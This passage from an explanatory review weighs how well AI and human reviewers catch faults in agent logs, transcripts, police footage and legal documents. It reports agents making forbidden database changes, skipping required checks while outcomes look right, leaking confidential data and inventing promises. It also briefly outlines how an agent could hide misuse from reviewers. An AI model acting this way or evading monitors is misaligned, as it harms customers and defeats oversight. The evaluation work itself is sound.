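| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 100% | 74% | 11 |
| Simple rule, no AI | 50% | 3% | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught far more failures than the older models, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the good work. When given the policy, it caught 100% of the failures but flagged 74% of the good work. The gap between these two rates, a measure of how well a reviewer separates bad records from good ones, shrank from 46 percentage points to 26. The policy hardly affected the two older models. Even with it, one caught none of the 11 forbidden changes and the other caught one.

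The simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes because each occurred in a task that called for no change. However, someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the rule doesn't check whether the agent changed the right thing. People found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule missed 29 of them, and in 25 of those the agent was supposed to change something but got the content or the timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53, compared with the rule's 24, so the two could be useful together.

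Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate recall with any precision, and one of the two labellers designed the study. But the larger sample makes it clear enough that the older models were too lenient, since they passed nearly everything.

Judging whether an agent had followed the policy was harder still. None of the AI reviewers matched the human labels significantly more often than always answering "compliant", which was right in 69% of cases. The two human labelers also agreed least on this question, so some of the reviewers' apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

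Im also tried using GPT-4.1-mini to check each change before it took effect. Without these checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the checks did not significantly reduce that rate. In one conversation, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the record, at character 950 of a tool result, but the software had cut each message to 800 characters before passing it on, so the false flag was reasonable given what the reviewer received.

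### How a correct result hides a faulty process

A reviewer can also miss a fault when the agent gets the right result in the wrong way. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a single AI reviewer caught 45% of defects when the final answer was correct. The reviewer was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, and it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, not the steps where most of the faults were. Im summarises the result as a finding about AI judges in general, which is broader than the study supports.

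Mohammadi built a simulated support desk and a script that handles every request correctly. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. A program then inserts one fault of a known kind, such as a skipped eligibility check, at a known step in a correct run.

The test has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In 175 of the faulty runs, the fault is "silent", meaning the customer still gets the right refund or the case still goes to a person as it should. In the other 125, the fault is "loud", meaning the outcome is wrong.

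Suppose a customer is entitled to a full refund. In one run the script checks this before paying, and in the other it pays without checking. The amount and the wording of the reply are the same in both runs, so no model, however capable, could tell them apart by reading only the reply. Qwen gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs of this kind.

Most of the 45% does not reflect real detection, because Qwen also flagged 33% of the correct runs. To correct for this, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Qwen flagged runs with silent faults only 4.8 percentage points more often than their correct versions, and the difference came entirely from faults that altered the reply.

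The same model did much better when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one:

| Reviewer | Silent faults flagged | Loud faults flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, request and reply only | 45% | 84% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, every step | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules, no AI | 43% | 100% | 0% |

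Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model from 2024, has the highest recall in the table, but it is useless as a reviewer because it also flagged every correct run. Recall on the planted faults is therefore not enough to identify the best reviewer.

With access to every step, Qwen caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. The only silent faults it missed were those in which the program added an invented promise to the reply. It caught nine of these 50, including all eight that used one of the four promises but only one of the 42 that used the other three. Qwen was much better at checking whether the agent had followed the procedure than at checking whether the reply was true to what had happened.

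The fixed rules also missed every invented promise, since none of them checks the reply. They missed another kind of fault too, in which the script looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that requires the tools to run in a set sequence, and it caught all 50 of these faults. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by an actual AI agent that the original rules had passed, because agents don't always follow the script's sequence.

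Qwen flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If one run in 20 were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, compared with about 9% for the version that read only the reply.

Silent faults also occur when real models do the work. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that in tau2-bench's airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the actions that changed data broke the policy even though the database ended up correct. A company that checks only results would miss these violations, and an agent that skips eligibility checks will eventually refund someone who isn't eligible.

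### Naming the fault and finding the step

Locating faults became a research task of its own in 2025, with benchmarks such as TRAIL and Who&When. Mohammadi's test allows all three tasks to be compared on the same records. When Qwen could see every step, it detected 257 of the 300 faults (86%). It detected the fault and also picked the exact step in 217 of the 300 (72%).

Qwen did less well at naming the kind of fault. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.61 across the six kinds, where 1 is perfect. This is not directly comparable with the 72%, but it suggests that locating a fault is not always harder than naming it. Naming may be difficult partly because the categories overlap. If the customer owes a restocking fee, for example, skipping the eligibility check also leads to a refund of the wrong amount, which resembles another category.

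Llama's results show that detecting and locating a fault are different abilities. It could not tell faulty runs from correct ones at all, yet it pointed to the right step in 74% of the faulty runs, slightly more than Qwen. So a weak reviewer may still help an engineer locate the fault in a run already known to have failed, but it would be no help in deciding which of 10,000 runs to look at. A benchmark that contains only failed runs would not reveal this inability to detect faults.

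Some faults have no obvious location. When a run stops too early, Mohammadi counts the last completed step as the correct location, so a reviewer that names the missing next step is marked wrong. That may account for much of the difference between the 257 faults Qwen detected and the 217 it located. Missing actions also complicate the advice to make reviewers cite the passage that supports a flag, because there is no passage to cite.

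These records are also very short, at about six steps each, so even a random guess would often be right. In a transcript as long as a novel, a reviewer has far more places to look, and a mistake may do no visible harm until hundreds of messages later. Qwen's 72% is probably higher than the same model would score at locating faults in real work.

### Which faults reviewers find and which they miss

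AI reviewers are most reliable when they are looking for a specific fault that a single passage is enough to show. They are less reliable when they have to combine evidence from a whole record or recognise something the agent expressed indirectly.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* provides a fairly direct comparison, since it asks different questions about the same kind of record. Three people labelled 200 runs by coding agents, and the majority decided each label. The benchmark then compared these labels with the answers of three models from late 2025. The table gives raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets:

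| Fault | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read too few or too many files | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did not do what the user asked | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Changed the computer's set-up unnecessarily | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Wasted computing resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

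For the question about files, the reviewer is given a list of the files the agent should have read and checks the log against it. Gemini's answers nearly matched those of the human labellers. Its agreement with people fell to 72% on whether the agent did what the user asked, which required following all the agent's actions and working out whether together they met the requirements. The paper also reports that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

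Some models can be unreliable even on an easy question. Claude and DeepSeek agreed with people about file reading in 85% of runs, but their kappas show that this was hardly better than chance.

Raw agreement on set-up changes and wasted resources is high, but these faults are rare and the kappas are near zero, so the agreement is no evidence that the models can recognise them. One of the benchmark's main findings, that agents compromised their computing environment in up to 53% of runs, depends on Gemini's verdicts, and the human check provides very little evidence about whether those verdicts are correct.

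Lù and colleagues found a similar contrast with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. When it reported that a web agent was repeating itself, it was right 78% to 93% of the time, depending on what it saw of the final web page. Repetition appears in the record as the same few actions over and over, but the model caught only 17% to 59% of cases. When it reported side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for, it was right only about 7% of the time. To recognise a side effect, a reviewer has to decide which actions the task required and what the others might cause.

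AI reviewers are also weak at detecting subtle leaks of information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office agents that search emails, chats and documents and then write to a colleague or an outside contact. Some of what they find is necessary for the message, and some should not be shared with the recipient, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, read each final message and decided which sensitive items it disclosed.

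Three office workers checked a sample of these decisions, and GPT-5.2's decisions matched the majority view among them in 88.0% of cases. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the workers flagged a leak and the model did not. In the other five, the reverse happened. A message can give away a secret without repeating its wording, which may be why the workers noticed more leaks.

The paper says that GPT-5.2 may miss a small number of subtle cases, about 10%. This appears to be a share of all decisions, since 43 disagreements at 88.0% agreement imply about 360 decisions, and the 38 leaks it missed are roughly a tenth of that. The share of leaks it missed must be higher, because not every decision involved a leak. The benchmark reports that the nine agents it tested leaked 14% of the sensitive items on average. If GPT-5.2 also flagged 14% of the items in the checked sample, it caught about 45 leaks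 and missed 38, so its recall was only a little over half.

That would also change the benchmark's results. In the sample, missed leaks outnumber falsely reported ones by 33, or about 9% of all decisions. If the same is true of the whole benchmark, GPT-4o's real leak rate was about twice the reported 8.8%. Fu and colleagues warn that their leak rates are a lower bound but expect the true rates to be only modestly higher.

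Results on omissions are mixed. Qwen caught all 50 skipped eligibility checks in Mohammadi's test, but it had a short written procedure that listed the check, so it could compare the steps one by one. The customer service policies in Im's study contain many conditions and exceptions, and the GPT-4.1 models missed nearly all the forbidden changes even though they were given the policy. Giving a reviewer instructions to check against seems to help most when it can turn them into a simple checklist.

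These studies test reviewers on records that nobody designed to deceive them. Mohammadi's program inserts a fault and leaves the evidence in place, and the agents in the other studies were attempting ordinary tasks. An agent or user trying to hide misuse could choose the kinds of action that reviewers tend to miss, spread those actions over a long record, or supply an innocent explanation. If this also deceived the human labellers, the reviewer's failure would not be counted as a miss.

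## What is lost when the record is audio or video?

A phone call or police recording, unlike an AI agent's log, usually reaches the reviewer model as text produced by speech recognition software. If the software gets a word wrong, the reviewer model judges the wrong word and usually can't detect the error.

### One wrong word can reverse a finding

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. It compares the software's text with a correct transcript and counts the words that the software replaced, left out or added:

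word error rate = (replaced + left out + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose an employee says, "I checked the account and I did not give him the password when he called the office again on Monday." The sentence has 20 words. If transcription software drops "not", the word error rate is only 5%, but the employee now appears to admit giving out a password. If it drops "again on Monday" instead, the error rate is 15%, but the transcript still shows the denial.

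Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, examined this problem in medical conversations. Two clinicians compared 298 patient statements with the software's versions and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other common measures correlated poorly with their judgements. One example of a dangerous error is transcribing "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding".

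The researchers then tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the same judgement. It agreed with the clinicians' settled labels 90% of the time (kappa 0.82), although the test set had only 50 examples. The model was also given the correct transcript to compare with the faulty one. An organisation with thousands of calls to review has no correct transcripts. This method could help it choose speech recognition software, but could not identify which calls the software got wrong.

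### Accents, noise and long recordings

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of speech from five US cities. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to the extract in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound, not from word choice.

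Newer systems still transcribe some accents less accurately than others. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available systems on 129 hours of role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents. The average word error rate was 7.1% for General American and 10.1% for African American Vernacular English, and all 12 systems did worse on the latter. Singaporean English had the highest average, 14.8%. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers. Most speakers recorded in quiet homes and on separate channels, so real calls would probably be harder to transcribe.

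If transcription errors cause false flags, an organisation could find more apparent misuse among its Singaporean staff simply because the software transcribes their speech less accurately.

How software divides a long recording can affect accuracy even more than the speaker's accent. In Beck and colleagues' test, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from 2023, had a word error rate of 10.7% when people had marked where each utterance began and ended, and 42.9% when a program cut the same calls into 30-second pieces. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, a newer model, had an error rate of about 8% either way.

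Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested 40 systems on accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech. The best, ElevenLabs Scribe, had an average word error rate of 6.7%. At 150 words a minute, that is about 100 errors in a ten-minute call. In the systems they compared by accent, the error rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher for non-native speakers than for native ones. The researchers work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology.

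Average error rates also don't show how often systems mistranscribe the words a reviewer may most need. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), most systems had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. A reviewer needs these words to check whether an employee quoted the right price or named the right customer.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also produce fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. The word error rate can't measure this on silent recordings, because it divides the number of errors by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

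*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of the invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false associations. Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia.

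These figures imply a harmful invention in about one clip in 260, which is more common than some kinds of misuse. If one clip in 10,000 contained real misuse and a tenth of the harmful inventions caused a flag, the false flags would still outnumber the real cases by nearly four to one.

How often transcription software invents words depends heavily on how people run it. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 without the usual safeguards, such as a filter that removes stretches without speech, and found that it produced text for 62% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. He chose this setup partly because some production systems lack Whisper's built-in checks. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which the same model produced text for 40% of non-speech recordings.

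Other recent systems also produce text from recordings that contain only noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25% of such recordings, FunASR for 29%, and the study's own system for 4.5%.

Training a model not to transcribe words when there is no speech may also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech. The model produced words for only 17% of the quiet clips, but it recovered 41% of the phrases that were in the audio, compared with 70% for OpenAI's model. A reviewer using such transcripts would see fewer false flags but miss more real cases.

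Zolkepli got better results by also training Whisper on text-to-speech clips containing the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best version produced text for 2% of the quiet clips and recovered 83% of the phrases that were actually spoken. It still produced text for 48% of a set of real recordings without voices, down from almost all of them.

### Who said it?

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. If a police camera records someone shouting "Get back or I'll hit you", the reviewer needs to know whether the officer or a member of the public said it to flag the right person's conduct.

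Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four AI systems on 27 publicly released UK police body camera recordings. The best system had a word error rate of only 5.7% but failed to assign 27.7% of utterances to the correct speaker role (officer, member of the public or other). The worst system failed on 47.6%. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can tell who made a threat.

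Meetings are also difficult, partly because people talk over one another. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) measures the diarization error rate, which is the speaking time that software misses, invents or assigns to the wrong person, divided by total speaking time. The rate ranged from 18% to 44% across six systems on clean recordings.

Most of this error was missed speech. Scribe v2 had a total error of 44%, of which only 5 percentage points were speech assigned to the wrong person. Some of the missed time may do little harm, because the measure counts short gaps between words as missed when a system labels only the words. For a reviewer looking for threats, the time assigned to the wrong person is more informative than the total. It ranged from 5% to 12% across the six systems.

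*The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) found that recognising people by their characteristic wording is surprisingly robust to transcription errors. But being able to tell that two transcripts come from the same person does not show which of two people in a room said "Get back".

### How a bad transcript changes the verdict

*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) gives two examples of bad transcripts leading to wrong verdicts. Models read transcripts of people's speech to look for signs of cognitive impairment. In one case, the recording was noisy and had overlapping voices, and the transcription software produced an unrelated transcript. Both GPT-4o and a small Llama model wrongly flagged the person. In the other, the audio was good but the transcript was missing, and GPT-4o still flagged the person.

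Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the second would have been easy to prevent. A system can check for an empty transcript before requesting a verdict, and a reviewer should be able to answer "cannot tell."

Even when a transcript's words are correct, an AI reviewer's verdict can depend on how the software presents them. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which changing how a text was divided and how much context was included shifted AI models' sentiment labels by 5 to 15 percentage points. A reviewer that reads a call in 30-second pieces may therefore disagree with one that reads the whole call.

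### Auto Review and the phone calls it checks

*Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger test of reviewing from imperfect transcripts. It describes how Infinitus Systems, the authors' employer, checks phone calls to US health insurers. An AI system calls an insurer, asks what a patient's plan covers and records the answers. After the call, a reviewer model checks those answers against the transcript, approves the ones it accepts and passes the rest to a person.

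The researchers tested it on 2,260 calls from July 2024 and focused on the three answers that most often needed correcting: the insurance employee's name, the call's reference number and the patient's group number. The first stage got 10% to 13% of these wrong, often because the software had dropped a digit or confused similar-sounding names.

Two ways of reviewing were tested. In direct verification, the model is given the recorded answer and decides whether it is correct. In direct extraction, the model finds the answer in the transcript without being given the recorded one, and the system approves the recorded answer only if the two match. An extra model can first correct the relevant passage by comparing ten alternative transcripts of it.

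A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that used direct verification had the best overall scores, with precision of 92% to 96% and recall above 99%. However, these figures describe approvals, not errors caught. Precision here is the share of approved names that were right, and recall is the share of right names that the system approved. Because 89% of the names were right to begin with, approving every name would give 89% precision and 100% recall.

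The published figures make it possible to work out how many errors each version would catch. The table shows the results for 1,000 employee names, assuming that 10.8% are wrong, as in the company's data:

| Version | Right names approved (of 892) | Wrong names approved (of 108) | Names sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, direct verification, corrected transcript | 891 | 78 | 31 |
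| XGBoost (an older type of model), direct verification | 590 | 27 | 383 |
| Gemini 1.5, direct extraction, corrected transcript | 426 | 10 | 564 |
| Gemini 1.5, direct extraction from audio | 107 | 2 | 891 |

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 saves people nearly all the checking, but it catches only 30 of the 108 wrong names. By the same calculation, it catches a little over half of the wrong reference and group numbers. Direct extraction from the corrected transcript catches 98 wrong names but leaves more than half of all names for people to check. Qamar and colleagues suggest using direct extraction for answers where a mistake would seriously affect a customer and direct verification for the rest.

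With direct extraction, correcting the transcripts also raised the average share of right answers that Gemini approved from 37% to 42%, while precision stayed at 98%. So some right answers had failed the review only because of transcription errors.

These are the company's own results for one component, with models from 2023 and 2024. The company says the full system has further checks and is considerably more precise.

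### Is it better to give the model the sound?

Some reviewer models can process audio directly, but skipping transcription doesn't necessarily prevent its errors. Qamar and colleagues say that Gemini 1.5 did poorly with audio and made mistakes like those of speech recognition, such as adding a zero or replacing a rare name with a common one.

The comparison is less one-sided when the same model reads the uncorrected transcript. Gemini approved 46% of the correct names from the transcript but only 12% from audio. With audio, though, it approved more of the correct reference numbers (39% against 30%) and group numbers (43% against 35%), with similar precision. People still had to do most of the work with either input.

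Audio has a clearer advantage when the evidence is not in the words. A transcript records "I'm fine" but not whether the speaker said it calmly or in distress, and it may omit a long pause before an answer. *Auditing generative audio calls for known-task audio-llm evaluation* (Geng, 2026) reports a test of vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter, in which transcripts alone gave 30% accuracy and specialised sound models reached 85%. Letting the system also consult a large generative audio model made almost no difference (92.5% against 92.1%), so a reviewer may need information from the sound without needing an expensive model to process it.

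Current audio models are also poor at some judgements that can't be made from a transcript. When Ayllon and colleagues asked models to choose which of 48 emotions a speaker was expressing, the best model was right for 23% of clips. Many of the emotions are similar, so this may be too harsh a test. The best model did much better, at 89%, when deciding which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly. An AI reviewer may therefore be more reliable at noticing that a caller has become angrier than at labelling a single remark as angry.

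Specialised tools were better than general audio models at recognising voices. The best specialised tool correctly decided whether two clips came from the same speaker 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the best general model. Guessing would give 50%.

In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), by contrast, an AI judge that read transcripts matched or beat one that processed audio on two tests of spoken AI responses. These results used the tests' original labels, and if those labels depended mostly on what the responses said, the audio would have helped little. Likewise, a reviewer checking whether an employee gave a required legal warning may need only the words, but one checking whether the employee sounded threatening needs the audio.

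### What AI finds in police footage

Audio still leaves out gestures and actions, so it may hold no trace of a person silently raising their hands or an officer silently drawing a weapon. Mustafa and Husain tested their own system on detecting events such as searches and handcuffing. Its F1 score was 63.1 out of 100 when it used both sound and pictures, and 56.5 when it used mainly pictures.

Using the footage also creates more opportunities for error. The recording did not support 13.6% of the events that Mustafa and Husain's system reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well, at 14.2%, while the weakest system reached 29.5%. An unsupported event could be an act of force that never happened, so Mustafa and Husain recommend checking every output against the footage before it enters a police record.

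All four systems did worst on three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, with event scores between 38 and 50. They also did worse on recordings longer than five minutes than on those shorter than two minutes. This is a concern because an officer's camera may record for hours, and violent encounters are often noisy.

The test is small, at 118 minutes in total, and the researchers' own system came first on most measures. People produced the reference labels by correcting suggestions from other AI models, so they may have overlooked events that those models missed. The researchers used another AI model to check whether the footage supported each reported event. Its results matched human judgments on 96 of 100 sample events, but only 25 of the 100 were unsupported, too few to estimate precisely how often the model accepts an unsupported event.

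*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) used footage from the police department in Rochester, New York. Its system divides each recording into 30-second windows and labels each one "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". Two trained people independently reviewed 500 windows without seeing the system's labels. One thought 278 deserved review and the other thought 59 did, and they agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.17).

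They disagreed mostly about how serious something had to be to count, since 56 of the 59 windows were also among the 278. A single recall figure for OmniEye would therefore mean little, because it would depend on whose threshold was treated as correct.

OmniEye was useful for deciding what to watch first. It also scores how unusual each window is, and the less strict annotator rated 60% of the 25 highest-scoring windows high priority, compared with 18% of all windows. But skipping the "Boring" windows would be risky. The less strict annotator would have lost 147 of her 278 windows, including 42 of the 90 she considered high priority, and the stricter annotator would have lost about 25 of 59.

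Keita and colleagues developed the system they tested. Some of them work for the Rochester police, which does not yet use the system daily. Results from one department also may not carry over to another. *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2026) notes that models often do worse on footage from a different department, camera or mounting angle.

Commercial claims have had even less checking. Truleo sells software that analyses the sound from police cameras and gives officers a professionalism score. The company says a study at one client, the police department in Alameda, California, found a 36% fall in uses of force. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?*, no outside group had completed an evaluation of Truleo by April 2024. Even if Truleo did reduce uses of force, that would not show how often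 its flags are right, since officers may behave differently simply because they know software is monitoring them. Mustafa and Husain also cite a system for analysing camera audio that two US police departments used routinely without anyone assessing its accuracy.

Screen recordings of AI agents using a computer raise a similar question about what to give the reviewer. In the web-agent tests by Lù and colleagues, reviewers got the agent's actions and the final web page but no continuous recording, so the results do not show whether a model watching the screen would notice a warning that appeared for two seconds halfway through the task. Unlike a police officer, a computer-using agent can leave an exact log of its clicks and commands, so a reviewer can use the recording to supplement the log instead of reconstructing every action from the video.

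## Do AI reviewers do better than human reviewers?

Recent AI models answering specific questions about short texts agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another. People still judge tone and context better in some cases. But human review is an imperfect standard, because people miss many cases, especially rare ones, and can read only a small share of the records.

### People miss more when cases are rare

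In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity probably doesn't explain all of these misses, since tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see.

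Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection rose only when the group mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and gave people feedback on their answers. False alarms rose too, so this remedy may have worked partly by making people more willing to report a target, much as lowering a reviewer model's threshold makes it flag more cases.

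Attention also fades over time. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report occasional double jumps of its hand. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the missed rare targets mostly to wandering attention.

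The effect of rarity on people searching images may not carry over to people reading transcripts. If it does, a person who catches 93% of cases in a test set where half the records contain misuse might catch only 70% when one record in 100 does. If an AI model receives each record in a separate request, earlier records can't affect its judgment, so rarity alone should not lower its recall, although its precision still falls.

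Human reviewers are also slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that a trained reviewer got through 10 to 15 customer service conversations in a six-hour day. At that speed, a company would need at least 667 reviewers to check 10,000 calls a day. These reviewers traced every error and how the agent recovered from it, so a simple yes-or-no check would be faster.

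### What lawyers learned from 836,165 documents

The longest-running comparison of human and machine review comes from American lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents the other side requests. Lawyers are usually looking for relevant documents rather than misuse, but both tasks involve finding a small number of records in a very large collection.

People can badly overestimate how many relevant documents they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, skilled searchers using keywords believed they had found 75% of them, but had found only 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2011) describe that study in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, then examine whether software can do better than people who read every document.

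Grossman and Cormack used data from a 2009 competition run by NIST. The competition used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, an energy company that had collapsed, and mock requests for documents on subjects such as shredding evidence or betting on football. Of the eleven teams that took part, they analysed H5, a legal search company, and Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo.

The Waterloo team searched for relevant documents and labelled what they found. A program learned from these labels and ranked the remaining documents, and people read down the ranking. They read every document they submitted, so this tested people working with software, not software alone. On average, the two teams read 1.9% of the collection for each request.

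For the comparison, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request without this help. Grossman and Cormack then calculated how they would have done on the whole collection:

| Request | Recall with software | Recall by reading everything | Precision with software | Precision by reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions (a type of commodity deal) | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
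| Deals under a particular accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, but the difference in precision was far too large to be chance.

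The 5% precision on prepay transactions shows that human reviewers have the same base-rate problem as AI reviewers. Waterloo's results imply that only about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, were relevant. The law students' results imply a false-positive rate of about 4.4%, so on the whole collection they would flag about 36,000 irrelevant documents and 1,900 relevant ones. Waterloo's false-positive rate on the same request was about 0.02%.

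Many of the human reviewers' misses were plain mistakes. A professional reviewer marked an email that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as irrelevant to the request about destroying documents. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed for two of the requests. They judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading, 31% were relevant under the written guidelines and 4% were debatable.

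### Objections to the 2011 study

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 teams because they expected those two to do best. The study therefore supports the claim in its title, that review with software *can* be better, but gives little evidence of how a typical product would do.

The ground truth may also have favoured the teams. The unaided reviewers' labels counted as correct unless a team appealed, in which case a senior lawyer decided. The teams could consult that lawyer while they worked, whereas the reviewers worked from the lawyer's written guidelines. Grossman and Cormack reply that these guidelines were more detailed than what the teams received. They also point out that a reviewer's mistake counted as correct if a team failed to appeal it, which helped the reviewers' scores.

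The sample also contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection. Grossman and Cormack think the reviewers would have done even worse on the full collection, because of fatigue and boredom. The low-prevalence effect makes this plausible.

### Do language models improve on this?

A more recent comparison at first seemed to show a large gain from language models. In a case study for the law firm Redgrave, Keeling and colleagues compared Relativity's aiR, a generative AI tool, with a review in which an older machine-learning tool selected documents and people made the final decision. For every 1,000 relevant documents, aiR would find 877 (87.7% recall) and include about 2,190 irrelevant ones (28.6% precision), while the older process would find 644 (64.4% recall) and include about 1,000 irrelevant ones (39.2% precision).

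*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) argues that these figures are not comparable. People had removed documents from the older tool's selection but not from aiR's, and removing documents tends to lower recall and raise precision. The two results also came from different thresholds. Relevance meant different things to the reviewers, to the person who wrote aiR's instructions, and to the expert who supplied the correct labels, so the scores may partly show whose understanding was closest to the expert's.

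When the reanalysis treated human review the same way for both tools, the difference in their effectiveness almost disappeared, whether people had the final say over both tools' selections or over neither. The higher recall in the original study is therefore poor evidence that the language model was better at recognising relevant documents.

Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bill GPT*, found a much larger advantage for AI in checking lawyers' invoices against billing rules. On individual invoice lines, the best models had an F-score of 81%, compared with 43% for the best group of human reviewers. The models also cut the average cost of checking an invoice from $4.27 to a few cents at most. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company with an interest in this result. AI could plausibly do well here, though, because billing rules are written down and a reviewer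 can check each line separately.

### Comparing AI with people on the same items

In a fairer test, several people and an AI reviewer label the same items separately. If two people often disagree, it is unreasonable to expect the AI to match both.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers on a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or claiming to have had human experiences. Six people labelled 90 chatbot responses, with two people labelling each one. The labels from Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark's reviewer model, matched theirs 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With 90 responses, this gap could easily be due to chance.

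A second round with 180 responses, 20 for each of nine behaviours, was less favourable to the AI reviewers. The table gives raw agreement, with kappa in brackets, for the whole set and four of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) | 79.4% (0.59) | 71.7% (0.44) |
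| Invented personal details | 95.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.95) | 87.5% (0.75) | 92.5% (0.85) |
| Imitating human speech | 75.0% (0.47) | 82.5% (0.65) | 82.5% (0.62) | 62.5% (0.30) |
| Flattery | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) | 65.0% (0.33) | 65.0% (0.38) |
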